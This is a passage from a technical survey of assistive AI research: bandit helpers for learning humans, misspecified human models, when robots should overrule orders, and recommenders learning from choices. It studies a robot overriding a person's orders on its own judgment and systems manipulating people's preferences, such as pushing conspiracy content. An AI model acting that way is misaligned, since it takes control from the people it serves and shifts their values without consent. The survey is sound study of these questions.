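The calculation also becomes unstable once the person has almost made up their mind, because a small counting error can then badly distort the estimate. In the example with 99 days of A and 24 of B, a rise in the probability of A from 99% to 99.9% raises the believed gap from 0.70 to 0.93. A rise from 50% to 50.9% changes it by less than 0.01.

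For this reason, the method uses only rounds in which the person picks something other than their overall favourite while both arms still have a reasonable chance (at least 40% each in one test). Such rounds become rare as the person's choices settle. The main error measure counts the error on all other rounds as zero, so it falls over time partly because fewer rounds are usable. In the simulations, the error on the usable rounds levelled off.

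### Which of the two a helper needs

A helper needs the person's running estimates to predict tomorrow's suggestion, but it needs the true values to decide which arm to pull, because they determine the reward. If it relied on the estimates alone, it would repeat the person's mistakes. For example, the greedy person who had one bad day with A believes that A is never comfortable. A helper that inferred this belief perfectly and relied on it alone would always set up B.

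The person's estimates are the right place to start, because the true values affect their choices only through the rewards they have experienced and how they interpreted them. Once the helper knows the person's estimate for an arm and has counted the trials behind it, it knows roughly what rewards that arm has given. It can then use those rewards to make its own estimate of the arm's true value.

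Suppose the helper has worked out that the person tried A for one day and was uncomfortable, and tried B for ten days and was comfortable on five. The person's averages are 0% for A and 50% for B, though the average for A comes from only one day. If the helper starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it expects A to be comfortable on 33% of days and B on 50%, and it calculates a 27% chance that A is better. With hundreds of days left, that chance is a good reason to try A again, even though the person and the helper both think B is probably better.

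This is the same calculation as in the five-day desk example, where the helper first reconstructed the record and then estimated the odds of comfort. Guo and colleagues estimate the true values directly, which works well after the person has tried B a few hundred times. But to be useful in the first 50 rounds, a helper has to track the person's beliefs and how much experience they are based on. This requires a model of how the person learns, which the helper can't get from the choices alone.

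Even a perfect watcher can't supply the extra days with A that would correct a greedy person's mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave for future work the question of what a watcher could gain by also acting through the person.

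## When the helper's model of the person is wrong

If a helper can't infer the person's learning rule from their choices, its designer has to guess the rule. In 2019, Chan and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong guess. They trained six helpers, one for each of their five learning rules and one for a noisily optimal person, and paired every helper with every kind of simulated person. The games had four arms and 50 rounds, as before. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone. Each row is a kind of person, and each column is the kind the helper expects.

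| | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
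| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The helper that ignores learning hurt every learner except the one who uses the upper credible limit. Epsilon-greedy people lost 3.95 rewards, and win-stay-lose-shift people lost 1.97. The simulated upper-credible-limit person makes many random choices, and may be the exception because a helper that goes by the most frequent choice removes some of that randomness.

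Helpers that expected the person to be learning usually did better than helpers that did not, even when they expected the wrong learning rule. This was true in 16 of the 20 pairings of a learner with a helper trained for a different rule. But in 11 of the 20, the learner still did worse than with no helper. Epsilon-greedy learners gained only from the helper trained for them.

The direction of the error also matters. A Thompson sampler gained a little with the helper meant for an epsilon-greedy person, while an epsilon-greedy person lost 2.18 with the helper meant for a Thompson sampler. This is probably because epsilon-greedy people explore too little, so their helper has to arrange trials itself, and extra trials do most people little harm. A Thompson sampler tries uncertain arms unprompted, so their helper can leave the exploring to them. If an epsilon-greedy person had that helper, neither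 of them would explore enough. Chan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Chan and colleagues point out that the epsilon-greedy helper improved results for all four learners who had room to improve. They write that the Gittins helper hurts performance "across the board", although their table includes a gain of 0.74 for the upper credible limit.

A designer who considered the five learning rules equally likely would expect a gain of about 0.8 from the epsilon-greedy helper and a loss of about 1.3 from the helper that ignores learning. This average is only a rough guide, because the five rules are not a sample of real people. Still, it suggests choosing a helper for how well it does when its model of the person is wrong, as well as when the model is right.

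### When to overrule the person

A helper that copies every suggestion scores zero in every row of that table, which is better than many of the trained helpers score. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows what a designer gives up by choosing this safe option.

Milli and colleagues model a person who knows what they want and gives a robot orders, but sometimes gives the wrong one. Worse mistakes are rarer. The robot sees the order and may do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot estimates the weights from past orders. They call the extra reward the robot earns, compared with following orders, its autonomy advantage. The advantage is zero when the robot obeys, so a robot that always obeys can't do better than the person.

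When its model of the person is correct, the best robot acts on its average estimate of the weights, and its expected advantage over obeying is never negative. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling them, but the gain takes longer to reach because their orders are less reliable evidence.

Some errors in the model do little harm. Suppose the robot picks the weights that make the past orders most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and assumes half as much noise in the orders as there really is. Its weights then all come out half as large, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically best robot is more sensitive to this error because it also has a prior, and the assumed noise determines how far the orders can move it from that prior.

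A missing feature is much more serious. Suppose the robot at the desk can set the monitor low, in the middle or high, and assumes that comfort either rises or falls steadily with height. The person likes the middle and orders it on nine days, but on the tenth they order the high position by mistake. No weight on height makes the middle better than both of the others, so the robot learns from the nine orders only that height matters little. The tenth order shifts its estimate slightly towards a preference for higher positions, and from then on the robot sets the monitor high every day.

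In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of those features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one, and it was more obedient than it would have been with the true model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

They also propose a safeguard. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order, but it also calculates what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever seen. With enough features, some set of weights makes almost any order the best choice, so a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with a single order. If it often disagrees, its features are probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. With a trial period of ten orders, this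 robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check would also catch the problem with the monitor, because no set of weights would give the robot a reason to prefer the middle.

The check would not catch a helper that ignores learning. It finds orders that no preference could explain, but a learner's mistakes look like the sensible orders of someone with different preferences. In a bandit, any arm might be the best, so every suggestion fits some reward function and the check always passes. The trial period could even make things worse, because a greedy person who is stuck with B would spend it suggesting B.

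### Wants and mistakes from the outside

Collecting more choices does not solve this problem. Suppose one person follows win-stay-lose-shift and finds A comfortable on 70% of days and B on 50%. A second person does the opposite, leaving an arrangement after a good day and staying after a bad one, and finds A comfortable on 30% of days and B on 50%. Both stay with A after 70% of days and with B after 50%, whatever the helper sets up. The helper can't tell them apart from any number of choices, but should give A to the first person and B to the second.

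We dismiss the second person as absurd because we know that people don't generally avoid what they enjoy, but that knowledge isn't in the record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Without further assumptions, a helper therefore can't rule out any reward function, and whatever it does, its loss under some of them is at least half the largest loss possible.

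A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as we do elsewhere in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Together, these two have to reproduce the behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Some silly explanations add almost nothing to that description:

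- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice.

A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer, though this is a conjecture. Even without that conjecture, simplicity fails to single out the right explanation, because reversing both the reward function and the planner, as in the desk example, barely changes the explanation's length.

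Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a helper needs some too.

The strongest one is a known learning rule. If the helper knows that the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, it can recover every reward and rule out the reversed person. The cross-test shows the risk of relying on this.

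A weaker assumption is that the person's average regret goes to zero. It also excludes the reversed person, who would go on choosing the worse arrangement too often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this assumption is enough to recover good actions, though not the size of the rewards. But it also excludes the ordinary win-stay-lose-shift person, who gained most from help in the simulations, because that person never stops going back to the worse arrangement.

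The helper could also examine the reasoning behind the person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to lose, to flatter her opponent Bob, and be judging by how confidently he plays. Her call fits both explanations. If we could inspect her reasoning, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half. That would tell us which explanation is right, but only if we knew what the quantities in her head stood for.

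At the desk, the robot might notice that the person rubs their neck on some evenings. It has to assume that this is a sign of discomfort, but that is far easier to accept than a complete theory of how the person learns.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how fast small errors grow. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues tested eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, on 20 small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each. When the watcher had the right model, seven of the eight biases could, at a suitable strength, make the person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. When the watcher treated the same people as noisily rational, it did far worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

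A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A helper that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

The watcher often did much better than this when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. In one test, the person weighed the next few steps equally and ignored the rest, while the watcher assumed that their interest in later steps faded gradually. Even with this wrong kind of short-sightedness, the watcher did better than when it assumed noisy rationality. The 2019 cross-test is less encouraging, since "some kind of learner" was clearly too broad a description. Errors also matter more for a helper that acts than for a watcher, because they affect what the person experiences next.

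Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the same question mathematically and get one bad result and one good one. The bad result is that when actions are continuous, such as desk heights, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the reward estimate badly wrong. Suppose the person likes the desk at 70 cm and nearly always sets it close to that, but very occasionally sets it at almost exactly 110 cm. If those rare settings are close enough to 110 cm, then 110 cm is the most likely single setting. A helper that saw only the 110 cm days, and assumed an ordinary spread around the person's favourite height, would put the favourite at 110 cm, even though its model would be right on nearly all the other days.

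This requires the person's quirks to match the observed data exactly, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. Their good result assumes that the person's choices respond to the reward in a regular way. Roughly, if a rising reward makes an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it more attractive again. Then the expected squared error in the reward parameters satisfies

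$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ is the true value, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c measures how sharply the person's choice probabilities depend on the reward. A better model of the person therefore lowers the maximum error in the estimate, but because the error is squared, D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve that maximum.

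For someone who is still learning, c can be zero, and then the bound gives no guarantee. The greedy person who is stuck with B, for example, chooses it however comfortable A really is, so their choices no longer depend on A's reward.

Hong and colleagues confirmed the good result in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, using simulated biases and one bias derived from human demonstrations. In 2021, Chan and colleagues had used only simulated people, partly because experimenters can't assign a bias to a volunteer. They also had no independent way to learn what a real person wants. Inferring it from behaviour or from what people say requires the same assumptions the experiment is meant to test.

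One way around this is to measure whether people are satisfied with the help, as Suh, Raj and colleagues did in their 2026 comparison of simulated users. Their study is direct evidence that the model of the person matters outside simulations. But the people in it had a task in mind, so we can't tell from it which errors matter most when the person is still learning what they want.

### Discovering a preference or changing it

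All these models assume that the person's tastes stay fixed while the person learns what they are. But if a helper sets up A for a month, the person's back may adapt to A. They will then ask for A more often, just as they would if they had discovered that it suited them all along.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change that state of mind. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, for a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at +100. If we add up the rewards as Bob feels them at each moment, influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone from the third showing onwards.

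The assistive bandit also adds up rewards as the person experiences them. The only reason its helpers have no incentive to change the person is that nothing they do in the simulation can change an arm's success rate. If the simulated people got used to whatever they were given, the same training would favour helpers that made people easy to please.

We could judge the helper by the person's initial preferences instead. Bob would be safe if he started out normal. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even after he had begun to recover. Initial preferences are also a poor standard for a learner, whose first opinion of an arrangement may be a guess. The final preferences are better informed, but a system judged only by those can do anything along the way, as long as the person ends up approving.

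Planning less far ahead removes some of the incentive to influence Bob, and a system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by doing so. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system would choose it. A short horizon would also discourage a helper from trying out A today to improve choices over the next few months.

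To define influence, we need a default to compare with. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides people's preferences when it puts them in situations where they act badly by their own standards. But this definition has no natural default, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. They call this the darker side of the case for disobedience, because a robot that served our preferences as well as possible would take control from us whenever we were irrational. Carroll and colleagues use what would have happened without the system as their default, and consider judging the system by the preferences the person would then have had. At the desk, this would build in the mistake the helper is there to correct, because without help the greedy person would have gone on believing that A is never comfortable.

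Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rule protects Bob, but only by making the system do nothing. It could also rule out useful experiments. While the person believes A is never comfortable, they would object to every day with A, including the days that would change their mind.

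One answer is that their belief about A is false, so it shouldn't be enough to stop the helper. That works if comfort is fixed and the person only has to find out about it. But we can't tell from the numbers in a model whether this is so. We could replace Bob's conspiracy theories with a standing desk that feels awful at first and he later loves, and keep every reward the same. Most people would then want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may not follow from the mathematics, and that someone has to choose it. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without a theory of how to do it.

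## Helping by recommendation: learning from what the person accepts, rejects or prefers

A helper with the wrong model of a person does less damage if it can only make suggestions. Suppose the robot at the desk proposes an arrangement each morning, and the person either uses it or rejects it. The person can refuse a bad suggestion, which they couldn't do in the assistive bandit. But the helper can no longer make sure the person tries an option, which is how it helped the greedy person who had given up on A.

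Sites such as TikTok and Yelp can generally track what people click on but not how much they enjoyed it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, show that a helper in this position can still find the best option for someone, but needs to make a great many recommendations to be very sure of it.

### A person who gives options the benefit of the doubt

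In their model, the person scores each experience and keeps an average for every option, with a margin of error on either side:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \log n}{n_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recommendations they have accepted so far, $n_i$ is how many of those were for option $i$, and α measures how willing they are to explore. The scores for each option have a standard deviation of 1. The person rejects an option only if its whole range lies below the range of some other option. If the ranges overlap, they accept. (The full model also lets the person's confidence change with their experience of the system. The examples here leave that out.)

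Suppose the person has accepted 100 recommendations, 64 for A and 36 for B, and α is 1. The margins are 0.38 for A and 0.51 for B, so the person rejects B only if A's average is at least 0.89 higher than B's, the sum of the two margins. With an α of 2, the gap would have to be at least 1.25.

If the person accepts a recommended option, it may be the best one, it may be slightly worse than another, or they may have hardly tried it. If they reject it, another option looks clearly better to them, so the rejected one is probably not the best. The helper therefore learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance. However, the person learns nothing from an option they reject, and an early rejection may be based on one bad day. The helper needs rejections from someone with enough experience to make them reliable.

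### Gather acceptances, then eliminate

The algorithm that Yao and colleagues propose has two phases.

1. **Gathering.** After an opening sweep through all the options, the helper recommends one option repeatedly until the person rejects it, then does the same with the next. Once the person has rejected every option, it starts again from the beginning. It doesn't rule anything out, because the aim is to give the person experience.
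2. **Elimination.** With all the options back in play, the helper always recommends the one with the fewest acceptances. It permanently drops any option the person rejects, and the last one left is its answer.

With K options, the elimination phase involves K − 1 rejections. Each could be misleading in two ways. The rejected option may be better than its range suggests, or the option that beat it may be worse. After N acceptances, each of these errors has a probability of at most $1/N^{\alpha}$, so the total chance of a wrong answer is below $2K/N^{\alpha}$. To keep this below δ, the helper has to gather

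$$N = \left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

acceptances before it starts eliminating.

With ten options and an α of 1, this comes to 400 acceptances for a 5% chance of error and 4,000 for a 0.5% chance. In general, when α is 1, the number of recommendations grows in proportion to 1/δ. If a player chose the arms and saw the rewards, the number needed would grow only as log(1/δ), rising by about 77% between these two targets instead of tenfold. The number of recommendations in the elimination phase also grows only logarithmically, so the extra recommendations come from the gathering phase.

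At one arrangement a day, 4,000 acceptances would take eleven years, so this method is impractical for arranging a desk. The numbers are more reasonable for short videos, especially since an "option" can be a whole category of videos.

The gathering phase doesn't annoy the person much. For them to reject every option in a round, even the leading option's average has to fall, so the highest average drops with each round. It can't keep dropping for long, so the number of rejections grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of acceptances, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with α = 1, people rejected less than 3% of the recommendations.

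### One bad first day

Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on this dependence on δ. We can see why from the example of a person who knows B well but has tried A only once, on an unusually bad day.

Suppose A and B are about equally good on average, but A's only score was z standard deviations below its average. The chance of a score that low is very roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. The person rejects A until their margin for it, $\sqrt{2\alpha \log n}$, reaches about z, which takes around $e^{z^2/(2\alpha)}$ acceptances. With α = 1, that is about 90 acceptances for z = 3 and about 3,000 for z = 4.

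Until then, the helper sees the person accept B and refuse A, whether A is slightly better or much worse. To be wrong for no more than a share δ of people, the helper must wait until all but the unluckiest have tried A again. This takes about $(1/\delta)^{1/\alpha}$ acceptances. The exponent in the formal lower bound is smaller by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small. How the minimum number of acceptances depends on the number of options is not known.

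Yao and colleagues present this as the drawback of learning from choices instead of rewards. But their proof suggests that the person's right to refuse matters at least as much. A helper that saw the rewards would still have only one score for A, and couldn't get another until the person accepted A again. The helper in the assistive bandit, by contrast, could simply set up A again.

### Willingness to explore

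Someone who is reluctant to explore is much harder to help. For ten options and a 5% chance of error, the gathering phase needs 20 acceptances if α is 2, 400 if α is 1, and 160,000 if α is 0.5. But a very exploratory person has wide margins and keeps accepting inferior options, so the elimination phase takes longer.

The 2021 simulations show both effects. This table gives the average number of recommendations the algorithm needed with 20 options:

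| Willingness to explore (α) | Target error 10% | Target error 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,070 | 71,225 |
| 1 | 2,113 | 7,827 |
| 2 | 4,752 | 4,892 |

The helper has to know α, or at least a safe lower bound for it, to decide when to stop gathering. If it assumes α is 1 when the true value is 0.5, then after 400 acceptances the upper bound on its chance of error is 20/√400 = 1, which guarantees nothing.

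### How the algorithm did against the alternatives

For each setting, Yao and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, for whom the best option was usually half a standard deviation better than the next best. They compared their algorithm with Track-and-Stop, a leading method for finding the best arm in an ordinary bandit. Track-and-Stop assumes that the responses to an option are independent and that their distribution stays fixed, which isn't true of someone who is learning.

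With 20 options, an α of 1 and a 5% error target, the new algorithm needed 2,421 recommendations and Track-and-Stop needed 3,161. The new algorithm found the best option every time, and Track-and-Stop found it 96.5% of the time. With a 1% error target, Track-and-Stop needed fewer recommendations (3,223 against 4,017) but found the best option only 94.7% of the time. Track-and-Stop can give too much weight to an inexperienced person's early rejections and then keep recommending the wrong options.

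Yao and colleagues put the same gathering phase in front of Track-and-Stop to test whether preparing the person better would be enough. With 20 options and a 2% target, Track-and-Stop succeeded only 34% of the time because it did not use the counts of how often the person had already accepted each option, which the new algorithm uses in its elimination phase.

Real people don't follow a rule exactly, so in another test the person answered at random 10% of the time. The helper waited for about a dozen rejections before dropping an option. With 20 options and a 5% target, it needed 3,062 recommendations and was right 97.4% of the time. Track-and-Stop was nearly as accurate but needed 10,097 recommendations.

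The formula also sets a very conservative length for the gathering phase. With 100 options, an α of 0.8 and a 1% target, it led to 238,579 recommendations. A much shorter gathering phase reduced this to 8,900, and the helper still found the best option 99.9% of the time. So the 1/δ factor describes unlucky cases, and most people are far easier to help. Yao and colleagues suggest tuning the length of the phase on test data. That is simple in a simulation but harder with real people, because the designer doesn't know their best option.

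### Choosing between two recommendations

No one can try every video on a site with millions of them. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes each option by d features and assumes that its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. At the desk, the features might be screen height, screen distance and lamp brightness. The person doesn't know the weights at first, but after a day with a bright lamp they know something about every other arrangement with a bright lamp.

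In each round, the helper offers two options, and the person picks the one that seems better. The person then receives the reward and updates their estimates, while the helper sees only the choice.

In this model, a small bias in the early recommendations can grow. Suppose the robot happens to offer mostly bright arrangements in the first week, so the person learns little about dim ones. When the robot later offers a dim arrangement that would suit them better, they may reject it because they underestimate how much they would like it. They then miss the experience that could correct their estimate, and the robot takes the rejection as one more reason to recommend bright lamps.

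The person can use any learning method, as long as their estimates become accurate for the kinds of options they have experienced. When they are unsure, they may favor unfamiliar options, avoid them, or switch between the two without any pattern. A single number, γ, measures how slowly they learn and how erratically they explore. It can be arbitrarily close to 0 for someone who learns efficiently, and it approaches 0.5 for someone whose choices hardly improve.

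#### The shrinking ellipsoid

Suppose at first that the person knows the weights and that there are only two features, height and brightness. Doubling both weights wouldn't change any choice, so the helper only has to find their direction, which is an angle. It offers two arrangements that differ only in height. If the person picks the higher one, the weight on height must be positive, which rules out half of all directions. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten correct answers can narrow it from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

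For more features, the helper keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the weights still possible. Each answer cuts the ellipsoid with a flat plane, and the helper draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the part that remains. This ellipsoid also covers some of the region the answer ruled out, so progress is slower than halving. With five features, each cut is guaranteed to shrink the volume by about 10%.

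A small volume isn't enough, though, because a flat disc has no volume but still contains many directions. The helper therefore cuts across the ellipsoid's two longest axes each time, until only one long axis remains. That axis points in the direction of the true weights. If all the answers are correct, the helper needs on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ questions to reach an error of ε.

A learner's answers may be wrong, so the full algorithm does one of three things in each round:

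- **Cut.** If the person has enough experience of the features that distinguish the two options, the helper uses their answer. It moves the plane back to allow for the largest error they could plausibly have made, so it removes less than half of the ellipsoid.
- **Explore.** If that allowance would make the cut too shallow to be useful, the helper gives the person experience instead. It offers two options that differ in opposite directions along whatever the person knows least about. Whichever they pick, they learn something about it.
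- **Exploit.** After a fixed number of rounds, the helper offers its best estimate as both options. From then on the person has no real choice, and their answers carry no further information.

The helper sees every option the person picks, so it knows what they have had a chance to learn about. It uses this to judge when to cut, but it also needs upper limits on γ and on the size of the person's errors, and a lower limit on how much they knew at the start.

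#### Regret and the speed of the person's learning

Yao and colleagues count the loss from both options in each pair, and prove that over T rounds the algorithm's total regret grows at most on the order of

$$d^2\, T^{1/2 + \gamma}$$

ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, and leaving out the factor for the number of features and other constants, this gives:

| γ | Total regret | Regret per round |
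|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The theorem covers only values of γ below 0.5. At 0.5, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the helper's recommendations may never improve. Doubling the number of features multiplies the limit by four.

For any γ above 0, Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $d\sqrt{T}$. When the person learns efficiently, the algorithm's regret therefore grows over time at close to the slowest possible rate. Nobody has yet shown whether a different algorithm could do much better with slow learners.

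In the 2022 simulations, most of which used five features, regret rose as γ went from 0 to 0.3, as the theorem predicts. The algorithm had lower regret than three existing methods for learning from pairwise choices. Two of those methods, which rely on a bandit algorithm designed for independent random noise, failed. The third did reasonably well with people who already had broad experience, but much worse with people who knew a lot about some features and little about others, because it has no way to fill the gaps in their experience.

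The comparison favours the new algorithm, which was designed for people who behave exactly as the simulated ones did. Each result is also an average of ten runs with the same hidden weights. Yao and colleagues conclude that a good recommender should show people a varied selection so that their later choices are well informed. This also helps the recommender, because it has to learn from those choices.

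### Paying people to choose

A payment might persuade the person who had one bad day with A to try it again. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies payments to a learner (the "agent" in economics) whose rewards the payer (the "principal") can't see. For example, a healthcare provider might pay patients to take their medication. The provider can often see whether they take it, but not how much they feel they benefit.

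In each round, the principal attaches a payment to every option, and the agent picks one based on the payments and their own estimate of each option's reward. The principal sees the choice and receives a separate reward.

Payments can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose someone stays with A when offered $2 a day to switch to B, but switches when offered $3. A must then be worth between $2 and $3 a day more to them than B.

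A learner's choices may contradict one another. The same person might have switched to B for $1 last month, before they knew how good A was. The principal therefore looks for the values that fit the record with the smallest total correction. It can recover only the differences in value between options, because making every option worth $5 more wouldn't change any choice.

These estimates become reliable only after the agent has mostly finished learning. Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of a mistake in round t eventually falls at least about as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The principal has to experiment with random payments more often than the agent makes mistakes. In the remaining rounds, the principal offers the smallest payment that should get the agent to choose the option the principal wants, plus a little extra in case its estimate is wrong.

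The principal's regret then grows roughly as $T^{11/12}$. If the agent already knows their rewards, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T \log T}$, according to *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023). Over a million rounds, ignoring logarithms and constants, these rates give about 316,000 and 1,000. Both figures are upper limits for particular methods, so the agent's learning may add less regret than the difference between them.

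An even simpler method works when the agent knows their rewards. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) find the smallest payment that gets the agent to choose each option by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If payments run from 0 to 1, twenty offers per option narrow that range to about a millionth. The principal then subtracts these payments from its own rewards and runs any standard bandit algorithm, with nearly the lowest possible regret. This wouldn't work with an agent who is still learning, because a single mistaken choice would permanently rule out the half of the range that contains the right payment.

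#### A principal with its own aims

In all three studies, regret measures what the principal loses, and the principal and the agent want different things. Suppose the principal is a furniture company that earns 0.6 a day when the person uses arrangement B and 0.1 when they use A. The person values A at 0.7 a day and B at 0.5. The company can pay them slightly over 0.2 a day to use B and keep nearly 0.4. A person who knows these values loses nothing by accepting, since B and the payment together are worth just over 0.7.

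But suppose the person believes A is worth nothing after one bad day with it. They will now use B without being paid, and the company keeps the full 0.6. The person loses 0.2 a day, and the company has no reason to correct their mistake because it profits from the mistake. Some of the company's random payments may lead the person to try A again, but only as a side effect of the company's own learning.

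A helper that shares the person's reward would have a reason to pay for another day with A. It would consider the payment worth making if what the person learns about A is likely to improve enough of their later days, whereas the company sees every payment as a cost and pays as little as it can.

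## Acting in order to find out what the person wants

A helper that controls the desk doesn't have to pay the person to try A again, because it can set up A itself. It still has to decide when to spend days gathering information and when to use what it has.

### Explore, watch, exploit

This decision is easiest to see in the preemptive mode, where the helper either pulls an arm itself in each round or lets the person choose. In sample games, Chan and colleagues found that the trained helpers went through three phases. At first the helper pulled all the arms about equally often, which gave the person a good idea of each one. It then let the person choose for a while and learned which arm they favoured. For the rest of the game, it pulled that arm itself.

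A helper trained for a noisily optimal person skipped the first phase, because an extra day with B would teach neither that person nor the helper anything. A learner's first choice is only a guess, so watching them is pointless until they have tried a few things.

In a simple case, we can work out how long the first phase should last. One arrangement is comfortable on 70% of days and the other on 50%, and the helper doesn't know which is which. The helper sets up each for the same number of days, then lets the person choose once. The person picks the arrangement that was comfortable on more days, or tosses a coin if they tie, and the helper keeps to that choice until day 100.

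| Days with each arrangement | Chance that the person picks the worse one | Comfortable days lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 26% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 18% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 10% | 5.2 |

Trying each arrangement for ten days loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 comfortable days, because ten of those days are spent with the worse one. The 18% chance of then choosing the worse arrangement for the other 80 days adds an average loss of 2.9. The total loss is lowest with about 12 days of each. Over 1,000 days, it is lowest with about 50 days of each, since a wrong choice would last much longer. If the person knows their preference from the start, the best number of trial days is zero.

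### A helper that designs the maze

In tasks with several steps, the helper can also learn by changing what the person is able to do. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a helper that never sees the reward and a person who knows it from the start. In their main example, the person moves a cart through a maze towards rewards whose locations only the person knows, while the helper unlocks the doors.

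Each episode has three steps.

1. The helper commits to a policy, which fixes the doors it will unlock in every situation.
2. The person sees this policy and plans their route accordingly.
3. They play the episode. The helper then learns either the person's whole policy or just the route they took.

Because the person knows in advance which doors will open, the helper is in effect choosing the layout of the maze. The helper can therefore see how the same person behaves in many environments, while a passive watcher sees them in only one.

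A person can visit only one of three rooms, X, Y and Z, and the helper chooses which rooms to open. If the helper opens X and Y and the person goes to X, X is worth at least as much to them as Y. That leaves three of the six possible rankings, and watching the person make the same choice a thousand times would still leave three. But if the helper next opens Y and Z, and then X and Z, it will have the full ranking.

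The helper can use distance to measure how much better one room is than another. If the person discounts rewards by 10% per step and Z is three steps further away than X, they will pass X only if Z is worth at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times as much. The helper can lengthen or shorten the route to Z to find the distance at which the person switches from one room to the other.

The general condition for a reward function r to be consistent with the person's response is

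$$(P_{\pi} - P_{b})\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}\, r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } b$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place when the person follows the policy the helper observed. $P_b$ contains the corresponding probabilities if they take action b instead, and γ is the discount factor. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$ is the total discounted reward from each place onwards under the observed policy. The condition therefore means the person could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to their policy.

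Each new maze adds more of these inequalities, and a reward function has to satisfy all of them. The inequalities would still hold if every reward were doubled or increased by 5, but this is harmless because the best plan for the pair would stay the same. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere also fits any behaviour, so the helper has to exclude it explicitly.

### A single maze that settles everything

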